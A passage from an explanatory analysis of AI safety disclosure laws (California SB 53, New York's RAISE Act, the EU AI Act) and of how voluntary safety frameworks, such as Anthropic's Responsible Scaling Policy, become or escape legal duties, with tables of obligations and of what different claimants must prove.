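The FTC normally needs a misleading claim or omission to act, so a company can reduce its exposure by making fewer claims. Disclosure laws limit this option by requiring companies to disclose some information. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The table gives the main duties for the most advanced models.

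| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar large developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessment | A safety framework and model reports, on similar terms | A summary of the training data |
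| What they report to the authorities | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documentation on request |
| Who enforces the duties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

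The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The EU requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and secure the models against theft. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and publish summaries only where necessary. European officials may therefore learn more than the public does, while California relies more on published documents.

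California also requires a report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of an existing model. Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 came after the law took effect. Lawyers could dispute whether the update was a substantial modification, but if it was, Google had to publish a report whether or not its own framework promised one.

California lets companies remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The public cannot obtain incident reports through the state's public records law. EU officials must also protect trade secrets. A reader may thus learn that a company tested a model for help with biological weapons but not which questions the testers asked.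 Withholding the questions is reasonable because they could be dangerous, but without them the reader cannot judge how hard the test was.

### From a voluntary policy to a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. If a company writes that it will test every new model for dangerous hacking ability before release, and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a fine. When the framework was voluntary, the company might have faced only criticism. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

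California's attorney general could ask a court to settle disputes such as the one over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, if the disputed passage was part of the company's framework under SB 53. The Midas Project could send the attorney general its evidence but could not bring the case itself.

The law lets a company decide most of what goes in its framework. A developer must describe, for example, how it sets thresholds and protects model weights, but it may choose undemanding thresholds. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies may respond to the law by promising less, since a strict promise exposes them to fines and a vague one creates very little risk.

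Anthropic separates its legally binding commitments from its voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is its document for SB 53. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond the legal requirements. Its transparency page still listed both documents in July 2026. The separation has a legitimate purpose, since a company that risked a fine for every ambitious goal might stop publishing such goals. But it leaves the more demanding policy outside the duty to comply. Anthropic therefore did not have to give California its reasons when it removed the commitment to pause from that policy in February 2026.

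In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was outdated. Its main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. If the promise had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could still have dropped the promise, but it would have had to publish a justification within a month.

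A company can be held liable for misdescribing its conduct under a voluntary policy. If Anthropic told customers that it had followed the Responsible Scaling Policy when it had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, and investors might sue if the statement affected the share price. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply. But Anthropic could lawfully break the policy if it openly admitted doing so and no contract or other law required it to do what it had promised.

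### What each claimant must prove

The table shows the usual position in the United States. State laws differ, and several of the claims against AI companies remain untested.

| Claimant | Funded project: what to prove | Funded project: remedy | AI pledge: what to prove | AI pledge: remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The operator caused their injury; for a suit against a development bank, also that its immunity does not apply | Compensation or an order to stop | The company's carelessness or unsafe product caused their injury; the pledge is only evidence | Compensation, or possibly an order to change the product |
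| Public funder | The recipient broke a term of the award; for fraud, also a knowing and material falsehood | Suspended money; for fraud, three times the loss plus penalties | The same, but only if the pledge is part of a grant or purchase | The same; none for a pledge made without payment |
| Donor | A restriction on the gift, a breach and a right to sue | An order to use the money as agreed, or its return | A charitable promise tied to the gift, a breach and a claim made in time | Similar, though Musk's claims failed because they were late |
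| Investor | A missed contractual target, or a specific and material false statement that caused a loss | The agreed payment, or damages | A specific and material false statement about safety that caused a loss | Damages; a large enough shareholder in a public benefit corporation may also seek an order to its directors |
| Regulator | A misleading claim that matters to consumers or investors | An order, a penalty or repaid gains, depending on the law | A misleading safety claim, or a breach of a disclosure law | An order or a fine; under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation |
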